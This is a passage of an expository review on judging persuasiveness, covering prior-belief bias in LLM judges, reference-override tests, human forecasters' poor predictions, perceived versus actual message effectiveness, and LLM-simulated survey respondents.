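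The voters had also recorded which side they agreed with before and after the debate. For 751 votes on abortion, gay marriage and capital punishment, Rescala and colleagues gave GPT-4 and crowdworkers the debate and a description of the voter, and asked where the voter stood afterwards. GPT-4 was right 44.4% of the time and the crowdworkers 39.9%, a difference that could be due to chance. But GPT-4 was almost as accurate (42.8%) at guessing voters' positions before the debate, when it saw only the proposition and the description. Its accuracy on the later question may therefore have come mostly from guessing people's politics rather than from the arguments.

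## Judges that mistake agreement for persuasiveness

An LLM judge tends to score a text higher when the judge agrees with its conclusion. This is called prior-belief bias, where a "belief" is a claim that the model's training has led it to affirm. The disinformation study found signs of this bias but could not isolate it, because its judges scored only false articles. *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge* (Zahraei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) isolated it by changing a single word.

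### One sentence and its opposite

Zahraei's team asked models to rate the persuasiveness of short texts from 1 to 7. One model gave "Drinking bleach can cure COVID-19" a 1, calling it dangerous and unfounded. It gave "Drinking bleach cannot cure COVID-19" a 6, citing its "reliance on evidence and scientific consensus", though the sentence contains no evidence. Human raters gave both sentences a 1, since neither offers any reason to accept it.

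The test uses ConvinceQA, the team's dataset of 27,756 arguments on 1,263 claims. Of these claims, 442 are misinformation, 348 are harmful and 473 are matters of opinion. The arguments take opposite sides of a claim and vary in strength, from a bare assertion to a developed case. For bare assertions, the measure of bias is simple:

gap = score of the negated claim − score of the original claim

Neither sentence contains an argument, so a judge that rated only rhetoric would have a gap of 0. The bleach pair has a gap of 5. These are some of the average gaps for harmful claims, using the first of four prompts:

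| Judge | Average gap (points) |
|---|---|
| Aya Expanse 8B | 2.56 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 2.51 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.86 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.68 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.57 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 1.51 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.78 |

All 15 models scored the negated versions of harmful and false claims higher on average. The largest average gap was about 3.4 points, more than half of the scale's six-point range.

The bleach pair is an extreme example, with a gap well above every model's average. An average gap of 1.57 could come from about five points on a third of the pairs and none on the rest, or from about a point and a half on every pair. Only the second would be easy to correct, because the gap is constant.

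The bias can also outweigh the quality of the argument. Zahraei and colleagues found that a bare assertion could score 6 or 7 if it matched the model's training, while a well-made argument for the opposite view scored 1 or 2. A safety team using such a judge could underestimate how persuasive a chatbot's health misinformation is, just as it could with a judge that penalises emotional articles.

### Judges that notice the missing evidence

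None of the four prompts removed the bias on harmful or false claims, not even one that told the judge to rate the rhetoric whether or not it agreed. Explicit instructions to set agreement aside widened the gap in 35% to 43% of the conditions tested.

To find out why, Zahraei's team read eight models' explanations for scoring a bare assertion at 5 or more. In 1% of these cases, the judge cited specific evidence that wasn't in the text. For example, one model called "Vaccines do not cause autism" persuasive because of studies by the National Academy of Sciences. In another 11%, the judge cited vaguer support that was also missing from the text, such as expert opinion.

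In the remaining 88% of these failures, the judge noted that the evidence was missing and gave a high score anyway. One judge gave a 6 to the sentence "You cannot tell a person's sexual orientation by how they look or act." It wrote that the sentence had no supporting evidence but was persuasive as a "generally accepted truth".

This makes the bias hard to fix with a better rubric. Reminding a judge to look for evidence won't help much if it has already looked and found none. The judge's explanations could also mislead a person who checks them, because a judge that correctly points out a missing argument appears to be working properly.

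A separate review step might work better. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) has a judge give a verdict, critique it for one named bias, and then judge again. The paper reports that models write effective critiques when critiquing is a separate task. But its tests cover biases such as favouring the majority's choice or attractive formatting, where the judge only has to ignore a superficial cue. It may be harder for a judge to ignore its own view of whether a claim is true.

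### When the bias appears in training

Developers usually train a language model on a huge body of text and then refine it in stages. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers. In preference optimisation, it learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked as better. The common version, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the model to make the better answer more likely relative to the worse one. Some developers then add reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards the model when a program confirms that its answer is correct, such as the solution to a maths problem.

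The Allen Institute for AI released copies of its Tulu 3 model from each of these stages, so Zahraei's team could measure the bias as it developed. The ranges below cover the four prompts.

| After this stage | Gap on harmful claims | Gap on misinformation |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 1.76 to 1.99 | 2.40 to 2.44 |
| DPO | 2.34 to 2.44 | 3.07 to 3.41 |
| RLVR | 2.38 to 2.48 | 2.97 to 3.42 |

The bias was already large after SFT, grew during DPO and then barely changed. One possible reason is that when preference data covers a topic like bleach, the preferred answer nearly always rejects the false claim. A model trained on many such pairs may learn that text rejecting misinformation is better in general, and then rate it higher even when asked only about persuasiveness.

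Zahraei and colleagues conclude that the training data causes the bias, not the training method, because the bias persists through all three stages. That conclusion is too strong, because each stage used different data and a different method, so the comparison can't separate their effects. The comparison also starts after SFT, so some of the bias may come from pretraining.

The team also looked for a cause in two publicly available safety datasets, which teach models what to refuse. WildJailbreak has 42 examples that teach a model to refuse claims of white superiority and none about Black superiority. WildGuardMix has 157 and none. The team compared these imbalances with results from its second dataset, RevealQA, which covers 81 social groups with 2,947 pairs of statements that differ only in their subject. Gemma 2 9B gave "Black people should be allowed to own property" a 7 for persuasiveness.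 It gave the same sentence about white people a 1, on the grounds that it perpetuated racism.

The imbalance in the data fits the imbalance in the scores, but this is only a correlation. A direct test would be to train the same model on balanced data and check whether the imbalance in the scores shrinks.

### Do true claims persuade more?

The judges might be right to score true claims higher, since readers may also find them more convincing. Most readers know that bleach is poisonous, so they will find a sentence saying it can't cure COVID-19 more convincing than one saying it can.

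People gave both sentences the same score, which counts against this defence. The defence also fails if persuasiveness means attitude change. A sentence saying that bleach doesn't cure COVID-19 can't do much to change the attitude of someone who already knows that, so the true sentence should get a low score.

Differences in truth also can't explain some of RevealQA's results. When the team asked GPT-4o-mini whether atheists or Jews were more moral, it refused to compare them. But it gave "Atheists are moral" a 5 for persuasiveness, "Muslims are moral" a 3 and "Jews are moral" a 2. No fact makes one of these sentences truer than the others.

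The most direct reply to the defence comes from an experiment with an invented person, Dr Soriel Anvik. The team fine-tuned one copy of OLMo 3 7B, another model from the Allen Institute, on 1,002 documents praising Anvik, and another on 836 documents criticising him. Since Anvik doesn't exist, neither copy could have learned the truth about him, so any change in the scores had to come from the training.

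The scores moved in the direction of the training:

| Training documents | Text about Anvik | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praise | "Soriel Anvik is smart." | 1 | 6 |
| Praise | A strong argument against him | 7 | 1 |
| Criticism | "Soriel Anvik is a criminal." | 1 | 7 |
| Criticism | "Soriel Anvik is compassionate." | 7 | 1 |

These are among the largest changes, and the reported average shifts were between about 1.0 and 1.7 points. The "before" scores also look noisy, because the untrained model gave a 1 to one unsupported compliment and a 7 to another. The team used a lighter form of fine-tuning for the praise than for the criticism, so the two effect sizes aren't comparable.

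The experiment shows that changing what a model believes can change how persuasive it finds an argument, but not how often this leads to wrong predictions about real readers. A judge that assumes readers share its beliefs will be least accurate for readers who disagree with it. These include people who are open to a false health claim, who are the readers who matter in a misinformation test.

The experiment also suggests that if a company fine-tunes a model on its own documents and uses it to compare advertisements or policy arguments, the model may overrate those that favour the company. Standard tests of the model's abilities would be unlikely to reveal this bias.

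### Essays and debates

Developers rarely need to grade one-sentence assertions, so the team repeated the test with longer texts, using 100 false claims and 100 harmful stereotypes. In one task, seven models graded well-written essays that had the same structure but different conclusions. In another, the models scored two debaters whose speeches had the same structure, one arguing for the true side and one for the false side. The team also swapped the order of the speeches to rule out position bias.

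A third task tested whether models would accept a supplied document that contradicted their beliefs. The table shows the four models with published results for all three tasks. The essay and debate columns cover harmful claims, and the last column covers misinformation.

| Judge | Points lost by a good essay with a harmful conclusion | Extra points for the true side of a debate | How often the judge overrode the document |
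|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 3.40 | 2.22 | 90% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.76 | 2.05 | 39% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.24 | 0.62 | 89% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.76 | 0.36 | 19% |

A model's bias on one task is a poor predictor of its bias on another. Llama 3.1 8B showed almost no bias on essays, but in another task it nearly always overrode the document. The prompt also affects bias. Asking OLMo 3 7B to explain its reasoning in the debates raised its preference for the true side from 0.36 points to 2.86. Across the three tasks, asking for reasoning increased the bias in 40% of conditions.

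Kim, Kang and Kim (2026), by contrast, want essay-scoring systems to take harmful content into account. In *Can Large Language Models Differentiate Harmful from Argumentative Essays?*, they found that language models and older scoring programs often gave high scores to well-built essays that promoted racism or other harmful views.

The two findings are compatible, because a harmful essay can get a high score and still score lower than an equally good essay with an acceptable conclusion. The models also often failed to recognise harmful essays, so they couldn't mark those essays down for their harmful conclusions. When Kim and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo to sort essays into harmful and merely argumentative ones, it identified only 46% of the harmful ones.

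The studies also assume different purposes for scoring. A teacher may reasonably want a racist essay to lose marks however well written it is, but a researcher studying whether the essay would persuade people needs a score that doesn't reflect the judge's disapproval of its views.

### Overriding a supplied document

A judge's own knowledge is often useful for fact-checking. If a web page says that bleach cures COVID-19, a judge asked whether the claim is true should reject it. But if the question is whether a summary matches the article it came from, the judge should go by the article even where the article is wrong. Ignoring a document also leads to errors when the document is right and the judge's knowledge is out of date.

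Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested whether judges can set their knowledge aside. They replaced the correct reference answer to each question with a wrong one. In one example, the correct answer was the goalkeeper Gianluigi Buffon, and the replacement was either a plausible alternative, the goalkeeper Jens Lehmann, or a random person who wasn't a footballer, Joyce John II. The judge then had to grade two answers against the new reference, one naming Buffon and one naming the replacement.

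To score 100%, a judge only has to accept the answer that matches the reference and reject the other. A judge that relied entirely on its own knowledge would get both wrong and score 0%, and one that rejected everything would score 50%.

The largest drops came from random replacements on SciQ, a set of science questions:

| Judge | Accuracy with the correct reference | Accuracy with a random replacement |
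|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 92.7% | 35.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0% | 36.2% |
| Qwen3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning version | 99.0% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |

The judges mostly went wrong by rejecting answers that matched the new reference. Plausible replacements caused smaller drops in accuracy, probably because they conflicted less with what the models knew. In a further test, accuracy hardly fell when the replacement was the judge's own wrong answer to the question, which confirms that the conflict caused the errors.

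Better prompts helped only partly. Stricter instructions reduced GPT-4o's drop on SciQ from 48.7 points to 34.1. Asking it to reason step by step increased the drop to 66.2 points with random replacements, but reduced it from 22.0 to 17.8 with plausible ones. The version of Qwen3-30B trained to reason did far better than the ordinary version, so training a model to reason seems to help more than asking an ordinary model to do so.

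Lee and colleagues also found smaller drops on questions whose answers change quickly. This is good for fact-checkers, who most need a judge to rely on a document when the facts are recent.

Models can also rely too heavily on supplied material. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) describes studies in which judges moved towards earlier scores, even when told to ignore them, and models relied too much on false legal sources that looked authoritative. Developers therefore have to test, for their particular task, whether a judge favours its own knowledge or the supplied material.

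### People have the same bias

Human raters also confuse agreement with quality. In *How Prior Attitudes Shape Argument Evaluation*, Yousefi, Deans-Browne and colleagues (2026) had 840 UK adults rate arguments about immigration across two experiments. Both people favourable towards immigrants and people opposed rated the arguments for their own side as stronger.

PsyPost's *people struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions* describes another study, in which researchers wrote inconsistent arguments by arranging nearly the same sentences to reach either a left-wing or a right-wing conclusion. Left-leaning and right-leaning participants both gave higher ratings to the version that matched their own politics.

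Human raters had no such trouble with the bleach sentences, perhaps because it is easy to see that a single sentence contains no argument. Their bias is also easier to manage, because people disagree with one another. Suppose each rater adds one point to arguments they agree with and takes one point from those they don't. If half the raters support a policy and half oppose it, these effects average out. Ten language models with the same bias that all oppose the policy would score arguments against it two points higher than equally persuasive arguments for it.

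### Newer models and milder claims

Most of the models Zahraei's team tested are small or old, and many have fewer than 10 billion parameters. But DeepSeek V3.2, which has hundreds of billions of parameters, had one of the largest gaps on harmful claims, so the bias isn't limited to small models.

GPT-5's results in the reference test are more encouraging, since its accuracy fell by less than three points on all four sets of questions. But following a reference answer is easier than judging persuasiveness, because the judge has an answer to compare against. A model could follow reference answers well and still favour arguments it agrees with.

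Other biases persist in more recent models. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* rates how well models resist bias, on a scale where 1 is best. Claude Opus 4.6 scored above 0.95 on three biases, including the tendency to follow the majority's choice, but only 0.788 on authority bias, the tendency to favour an answer because it cites an authority. Gemma 4 26B scored 0.510 on authority bias. None of these studies measured prior-belief bias in the strongest models of late 2026.

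The choice of claims also limits how far the results generalise. The largest gaps come from misinformation and harmful stereotypes, which developers train models to reject. The bias may be smaller on questions such as rent control or school starting times, where models usually don't take sides. It could also be harder to spot there, because nobody can predict which side a model will favour.

A developer can quickly check a judge for this bias by writing equally good arguments for both sides of each question and comparing the judge's scores. If one side consistently scores higher, a small group of human raters from both sides can show whether readers share the preference.

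## People also predict persuasion poorly

An LLM judge's agreement with human raters is good evidence of its accuracy only if the raters are usually right. Raters are often wrong about persuasiveness, because people are poor at predicting which messages will change minds, even when persuading voters is their job.

### Campaign professionals and the public

For *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public* (2024), Broockman, Kalla and colleagues collected 172 short messages on 21 American political issues from sources such as advocacy groups' voter guides and politicians' social media accounts. One message in favour of legalising marijuana cited a poll in which 66% of Americans supported legalisation, while a message against it warned of an increase in drug-related crime.

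The team first randomly assigned 23,167 people either to read messages on three issues or to a control group that read none, then asked everyone for their opinions. They used the resulting 67,215 observations to estimate each message's treatment effect.

Next, 1,524 political practitioners and 21,247 members of the public predicted the effects. The practitioners worked for campaigns, polling firms and advocacy groups, and 91% had helped develop messages, according to Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024). Cosmos' *No-one is good at judging spin* reports that 65% had worked in politics for more than a decade.

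Both groups did barely better than chance. The public expected larger effects than the practitioners did, but once Broockman and colleagues adjusted for this, the practitioners did not do meaningfully better than the public. Highly experienced practitioners and self-described experts on an issue did no better. Since 72% of the practitioners were Democrats, the results are less informative about Republican professionals.

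Noise in the measured effects may account for some of the errors. The experiment had at most about 390 observations per message. If attitudes had a standard deviation of 25 points on a 100-point scale, each estimated effect would be uncertain by at least 2.5 points either way, and some correct predictions would count as wrong. But the practitioners also disagreed with one another, according to an interview with Broockman that Stafford cites in *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor*. Noise in the experiment can't explain that disagreement, because practitioners who shared a reliable sense of what works would have made similar predictions however noisy the experiment was.

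The task is also hard because messages differ so little in their effects. O'Keefe and Hoeken reviewed 1,149 studies of 30 choices that message writers make, such as whether to tell a story or mention the other side's arguments. The typical difference between two options was a correlation of about 0.10, or roughly a fifth of a standard deviation. With a difference that small, someone who reads the better version will end up with a more favourable attitude than someone who reads the worse one only about 56% of the time. Few people could learn from experience which version works better when the odds are so close to even.

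Small differences can still matter to a campaign that reaches millions of voters. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) studied 617 campaign adverts with over 500,000 respondents. It found small but meaningful differences between adverts, which experiments could detect but were hard to predict.

### Expecting too much or too little

People can even be wrong about whether a message will help or backfire. In *Divergence between predicted and actual perception of climate information*, Tohidi, Balietti and colleagues (2025) asked 795 people to predict how 60 news articles about climate change would affect readers, including climate sceptics. Climate advocates expected that the articles would not change sceptics' attitudes, and sceptics expected them to make other sceptics more sceptical.

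Tohidi and colleagues then ran the experiment with 1,000 American sceptics. Two thirds read one of the 60 climate articles, and the rest read about an unrelated subject such as space exploration. The climate articles raised concern about climate change by more than 0.2 standard deviations. Forecasters who were sceptics themselves predicted this no better than other forecasters did, although the readers shared their views.

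The public overestimated how persuasive the campaign messages would be, and these forecasters underestimated the climate articles, so researchers can't correct human predictions by scaling them all up or all down.

Some forecasts are informative. In *Politicizing mask-wearing*, 1,034 academics, practitioners and laypeople predicted how well seven messages would encourage Republicans and Democrats to wear masks. Their forecasts correlated with the measured effects, though all three groups overestimated them. The academics and practitioners did better than the laypeople, unlike in the campaign study. Because the study tested only seven messages, the result may not hold for other messages.

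### Do ratings identify the better message?

Health campaigns often choose between drafts of an advert by showing them to members of the target audience, asking how convincing each one is, and using the draft with the highest average rating. Communication researchers call this rating perceived message effectiveness and have argued for years about how well it predicts a message's actual effect.

*The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages* (2007), a meta-analysis of 40 results, found a correlation of 0.41 between perceived effectiveness and attitude, after correcting for unreliable measurement. It concludes that ratings of perceived effectiveness are valuable for testing messages before a campaign.

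Daniel O'Keefe, a communication researcher, replies that this kind of correlation compares people, whereas a campaign needs to compare messages. The correlation shows that people who rate a message highly tend to have more favourable attitudes afterwards, but not whether the message with the higher average rating also has the larger average effect.

An invented example shows how a leaflet's rated persuasiveness can differ from its effect on readers' opinions. A city has written two leaflets in favour of starting school later. It randomly gives each leaflet to three people, one who opposed the idea beforehand, one who was undecided and one who supported it. They rate the leaflet's persuasiveness from 1 to 7, then their own support for the idea from 0 to 100.

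| Reader's view beforehand | Leaflet A: rating | Leaflet A: support | Leaflet B: rating | Leaflet B: support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposed | 3 | 30 | 2 | 35 |
| Undecided | 5 | 50 | 4 | 55 |
| In favour | 7 | 70 | 6 | 75 |
| Average | 5 | 50 | 4 | 55 |

Across the six readers, the correlation between rating and support is 0.90. But leaflet A has the higher average rating even though leaflet B produces more support, so a city that relied on the ratings would print the less effective leaflet.

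The correlation in the example comes from the readers' starting views. People who already want a later start like a leaflet that agrees with them, and they also support the idea afterwards. O'Keefe suggests the same thing happens in real studies. Smokers who were already thinking about quitting rated anti-smoking adverts as more effective, and people who had received the HPV vaccine gave higher ratings to messages promoting it. A smoker who has already set a date to quit may praise an advert and then quit as planned, even if the advert made no difference.

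O'Keefe also tested directly whether ratings predict which message is more effective. In a 2018 review of 151 pairs of messages, the higher-rated message was more effective in 58% of pairs, which was not significantly different from chance. Across 35 studies, the average rank correlation between messages' ratings and their effects was −0.05. Treating the 151 pairs as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of about 50% to 66% for the 58% figure, so the ratings may contain some information, but probably not much.

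*The effects of short messages encouraging prevention behaviors* reports a similar result from early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Participants rated several short messages as significantly more persuasive than a control message. The researchers then gave four messages to separate groups and measured whether people intended to follow public health guidelines. All four worked better than no message, but none consistently beat a standard public health message. One that appealed to reciprocity seemed to at first, but its advantage was no longer significant in a repeat test about two weeks later.

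### The case for using ratings

Joseph Cappella, another communication researcher, argued in a 2018 reply to O'Keefe that perceived effectiveness is a reliable, valid and efficient measure of persuasiveness. Kim and Cappella (2019), in *Reliable, valid and efficient evaluation of media messages*, describe a way to collect ratings for large numbers of messages and choose the most promising for further testing. They call the ratings "acceptable surrogates for actual effectiveness" for a wide variety of messages.

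Ratings may still make testing more efficient. A campaign with 200 drafts may not be able to afford an experiment on all of them, but it could use ratings to discard the worst and test the rest. The ratings would only have to be accurate enough to identify very weak drafts. That might be possible even if they can't separate two professional adverts, just as LLM judges do better when texts are far apart in quality. But if the correlation between messages' ratings and effects is really close to zero, screening would also discard many good drafts.

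*Examining the longitudinal relationship between perceived and actual message effectiveness* (Ma, Gottfredson and colleagues, 2024) provides some of the better evidence that people's ratings of a message predict its effect. The researchers randomly assigned 1,514 American adolescents to watch either adverts against vaping or control videos over three weeks. The adverts received higher ratings than the control videos at the first visit, and adolescents who watched them were less susceptible to vaping at the last visit. Ratings from the first visit also predicted susceptibility at every visit.

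However, Ma and colleagues compared adverts only with control videos. Recognising that an anti-vaping advert will discourage vaping more than a control video is much easier than choosing the better of two adverts. The prediction of susceptibility from earlier ratings is also a comparison between people, so it is open to O'Keefe's objection.

In a statistical analysis of the trial, ratings of an advert's potential to affect behaviour accounted for the adverts' whole effect, while ratings of the message itself accounted for only part of it. This suggests that a developer who has to rely on ratings may do better to ask readers whether a text makes them want to do something than whether it is convincing.

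### Attitudes, intentions and behaviour

Measuring attitudes avoids the need for ratings, but campaigns usually aim to get people to do something, such as vote or stop smoking. Behaviour is often impractical to measure, so researchers need to know whether the message that changes attitudes most will also change behaviour most.

Messages that change attitudes more generally also change behaviour more, according to *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* (O'Keefe, 2021). O'Keefe drew on 317 studies of 22 ways to vary a message and compared the effects on different outcomes within the same study. The relative effectiveness of the messages was "strikingly similar" whether researchers measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour, and intentions were an especially good guide to behaviour. This supports using attitude change as a practical outcome, since an experiment can measure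 it with a few survey questions.

In Tohidi and colleagues' experiment, the climate articles raised concern but overall didn't change support for climate policies, intentions to act or donations. So even if attitudes are a good guide to which of two messages works better, they may not reliably predict whether either will change what people do.

*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) presents a more serious challenge. In two experiments with 14,779 UK adults, AI models tried to persuade people in conversation to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. In the second experiment, these conversations raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points compared with conversations on a neutral topic.

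The approaches that changed attitudes most did not produce the most signatures. In the first experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues combined five models with three types of conversation. Across these 15 conditions, the correlation between the effect on support for the petition and the effect on signing was 0.05. In the second experiment, it was 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies.

These correlations are very uncertain because there were few conditions. With 15 conditions, a correlation of 0.05 has a 95% confidence interval of about −0.47 to 0.55, so a moderate relationship remains possible. Comparing the prompts gives clearer evidence. In the first experiment, telling a model to provide information about the issue increased support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for other prompts, but it increased signing by about 12 percentage points, compared with 13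 for the others. In the second experiment, the same strategy was among the best at changing attitudes and the worst at getting signatures.

Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that changing people's minds and getting them to act are different processes. Attitudes changed mostly among people who hadn't supported the petition, while signing increased mostly among people who already had. For example, someone who already opposes nuclear weapons doesn't need another argument against them but may need encouragement to sign.

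O'Keefe's review covers far more studies, but Hackenburg and colleagues tested AI models in conversation, which is closer to how many people now encounter AI persuasion. Attitude change remains the right outcome for a benchmark of how well a text changes minds, but a developer who wants to know whether a model can get people to sign petitions or give money should measure those actions directly.

### Training a judge on ratings

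A judge trained to match human ratings will learn the raters' mistakes too. If it reproduced the average ratings perfectly, its accuracy at picking the more effective message would equal theirs, which was 58% in O'Keefe's 2018 review.

An imperfect copy would probably do worse. In the comparison of arguments about single-use plastics, GPT-5-mini chose the same argument as the human majority in 72% of pairs. Suppose the majority's choice was the more effective one 58% of the time, and that GPT-5-mini's disagreements with the majority had nothing to do with effectiveness. The chance of GPT-5-mini choosing the more effective argument would then be:

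0.72 × 0.58 + 0.28 × 0.42 ≈ 0.54

A judge that agrees with people 72% of the time does respectably on the usual measure, but it would predict what persuades people only four percentage points better than a coin toss.

Collecting more ratings wouldn't remove mistakes that the raters share, such as a belief that polished prose changes minds, just as adding LLM judges to a panel doesn't remove a shared bias.

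Participants in a randomised experiment only report their own views, so they don't need to know what persuades people. This makes their measured attitudes a more reliable standard for testing a judge than ratings of persuasiveness. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* applies the same standard to messages written by language models.

Measured outcomes may also be better material for training, as the small neural network that beat crowdworkers at predicting ChangeMyView deltas suggests.

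## Simulating the audience instead of asking for a verdict

A researcher can also ask a language model to simulate the audience instead of scoring the message. The model answers survey questions as many different people might, some who have read a leaflet and some who haven't, and the researcher compares the two groups' answers. Researchers call the simulated people synthetic respondents and the method silicon sampling. Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues used it in a 2026 *Nature* paper, which gives the strongest evidence so far that models can estimate how people will respond to a message.

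### How GPT-4 predicted 469 effects

The team collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 119,330 participants and 469 treatment effects in total. The original researchers had preregistered all 70, meaning they had recorded their plans in advance, which makes it harder to drop disappointing results. Ashokkumar and colleagues then used GPT-4 to predict the effects:

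1. They described hypothetical people who together resembled the US population.
2. They gave GPT-4 one description, the material that participants in one condition saw, and the survey question.
3. They asked how that person would answer.
4. They repeated this for other people and other conditions.
5. They averaged the simulated answers in each condition and took the difference between conditions as the predicted effect.

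If simulated readers of the leaflet on later school starts gave an average answer of 66 out of 100, and a simulated control group gave 60, the predicted effect would be 6 points. The prediction comes from comparing the two averages, not from asking GPT-4 whether the leaflet is persuasive.

The predictions correlated strongly with the measured effects. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2024), the working paper that preceded the *Nature* version, reported a correlation of 0.85 from slightly different totals of 476 effects and 105,165 participants.

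GPT-4's training data might have included reports of some of these experiments, so the team separately checked those that nobody had published or posted by the time the data ended. The correlation remained high, at 0.90 in the working paper, which makes memorisation an unlikely explanation. It doesn't show that GPT-4 did better without the published results, because the two figures come from different sets of experiments. Predictions from prominent open-weight models also correlated highly with the measured effects, so other teams can repeat the work even if OpenAI changes or retires GPT-4.

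GPT-4 was about as accurate as pooled human forecasts, which are harder to match than a single person's because averaging many guesses cancels out some individual errors. Steve Bickley, a researcher at Queensland University of Technology, notes in a commentary on the paper that combining GPT-4's predictions with the human forecasts was more accurate than using either alone.

### Right order, wrong size

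GPT-4 also predicted effects about twice as large as the real ones, according to Bickley. The high correlation doesn't rule this out, because doubling every prediction leaves the correlation unchanged.

The exaggeration matters when a researcher uses the predictions to plan an experiment. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs roughly this many people, where σ is the standard deviation of attitudes and δ is the effect:

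n ≈ 16σ² / δ²

If the standard deviation is 25 points and the model predicts an effect of 4 points, the experiment would need 625 people per group. If the true effect is only 2 points, it needs 2,500 per group, and with 625 it would detect the effect less than a third of the time. Halving every prediction would correct the sample size, but only if the model exaggerates new effects by about the same factor as old ones.

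### Varied experiments and similar messages

Simulating readers may work better than asking for a verdict, which could explain why GPT-4 succeeded while LLM judges failed. But Anthropic's automatic version and the models that Pohl and colleagues tested also simulated readers, and both predicted people's responses poorly.

A more likely explanation is that GPT-4 had an easier quantity to predict. The 70 experiments averaged about 1,700 participants each, so much of the random variation between people had averaged out of the measured effects. A judge predicting a ChangeMyView delta has to guess how one person responded.

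The experiments also covered many subjects, and effects that differ a lot are easier to rank. Suppose three experiments on different subjects have effects of 1, 6 and 12 points. A model whose predictions are typically off by 2 points will usually rank them correctly. But if three leaflets about school starting times have effects of 2, 2.5 and 3 points, a model with errors of the same size will often rank them incorrectly.

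By the formula given earlier for narrower samples, a correlation of 0.85 would fall to about 0.37 if the effects of messages on one topic varied a quarter as much as effects across the archive. The one-quarter ratio is an assumption, and noise in the measured effects would lower the correlation further.

Ashokkumar and colleagues' second archive is closer to the problem of choosing between leaflets. It contains 606 effects from 15 megastudies, which are large experiments that test many interventions against the same outcome. GPT-4's correlations were lower there, though still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasters. The headline result in *Nature* is therefore weak evidence of how well GPT-4 would choose between two drafts of the same advert.

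Human forecasts show a similar pattern. Pooled forecasts were accurate across the varied experiments, while campaign professionals did barely better than chance at predicting the effects of political messages. The comparison is rough because pooling improves forecasts, but it suggests that much of the difficulty comes from the task itself.

*LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) also notes that the working paper's predictions correlated weakly with the results of field experiments and with differences in how demographic groups respond to a treatment. A campaign needs to predict those differences to decide which voters should receive a leaflet.

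Even imperfect rankings could help someone choose harmful messages. The team tested whether GPT-4 could identify social media posts likely to reduce people's intention to get a COVID-19 vaccine. Bickley points out that a model that refuses to write anti-vaccination posts could still help someone pick the most effective ones from an existing collection.

### Stereotyped respondents

Several audits have compared synthetic respondents with real ones on ordinary surveys. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) tested how well four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, could predict people's survey answers from their demographics. The real respondents came from the US General Social Survey and the World Values Survey, which covered 63 countries.

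As a baseline, the researchers built a lookup table that predicted each person's answer from the most common answer among real people with the same demographics. On the American survey, the models at best matched the table. On the international survey, they were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than the best simple method. The models reproduced the overall distribution of answers reasonably well, so a developer who checked only the totals would have missed the problem.

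The models also treated demographics as far more informative than they are. The researchers measured the share of the variation in answers that a person's group explains:

share explained = variation between group averages / total variation

Political leaning explained about 1.5% of the variation in people's confidence in banks in the American survey, but up to about 67% in the simulated answers. A simulated conservative and a simulated liberal would therefore usually give different answers, even though real ones could easily give the same answer.

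This kind of stereotyping could badly mislead a campaign. The models exaggerated the gaps between groups by a factor of two to four. When the researchers used the simulated answers to choose which group to target, the choice was wrong in half of the American cases and most of the international ones. The more capable models stereotyped at least as strongly as the smallest one.

GPT-4's predictions in the *Nature* study were fairly accurate across demographic groups, although somewhat more accurate for white and Republican samples. A model can predict an average effect correctly even when it gets individual responses wrong, as long as its errors in the message and control groups are similar enough to cancel out.

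Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, tested 37 models on a 68-question workplace survey that 263 Lithuanian employees had completed. They combined six measures of similarity to the human data into one score. The best model scored 0.81, compared with 0.89 for the real answers of the 100 employees it was simulating. A statistical method that used no language model scored 0.82 by generating answers with the same patterns as other employees' answers.

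The models usually got the direction of relationships right, such as whether people who scored higher on one scale also scored higher on another. But each simulated employee's answers varied too little across questions, with a standard deviation of 0.79 compared with 1.19 for real employees. The simulated data also showed statistically significant indirect effects on four of seven pathways where the human data showed none. A researcher relying on the simulation could therefore have reported false findings about employees.

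*AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026) describes a study in which "digital twins", agents modelled on specific people, did not reproduce those people's views.

### Realistic answers, wrong effects

All of these audits concern the opinions people already hold. Persuasion is a change in those opinions, and a simulation that gets them roughly right can still be badly wrong about how a message changes them.

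Suppose support for later school starts averages 58 in a real control group and 60 among people who read a leaflet. One simulation gives averages of 48 and 50, which are both 10 points too low, but it gets the 2-point effect right. Another gives 57 and 63, which are much closer to the real averages, but its 6-point effect is three times the real one.

Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, tested how often this happens. They had GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku simulate the participants in an experiment with 59,508 people in 62 countries. The experiment included 11 interventions meant to influence climate beliefs, support for climate policies and environmental action.

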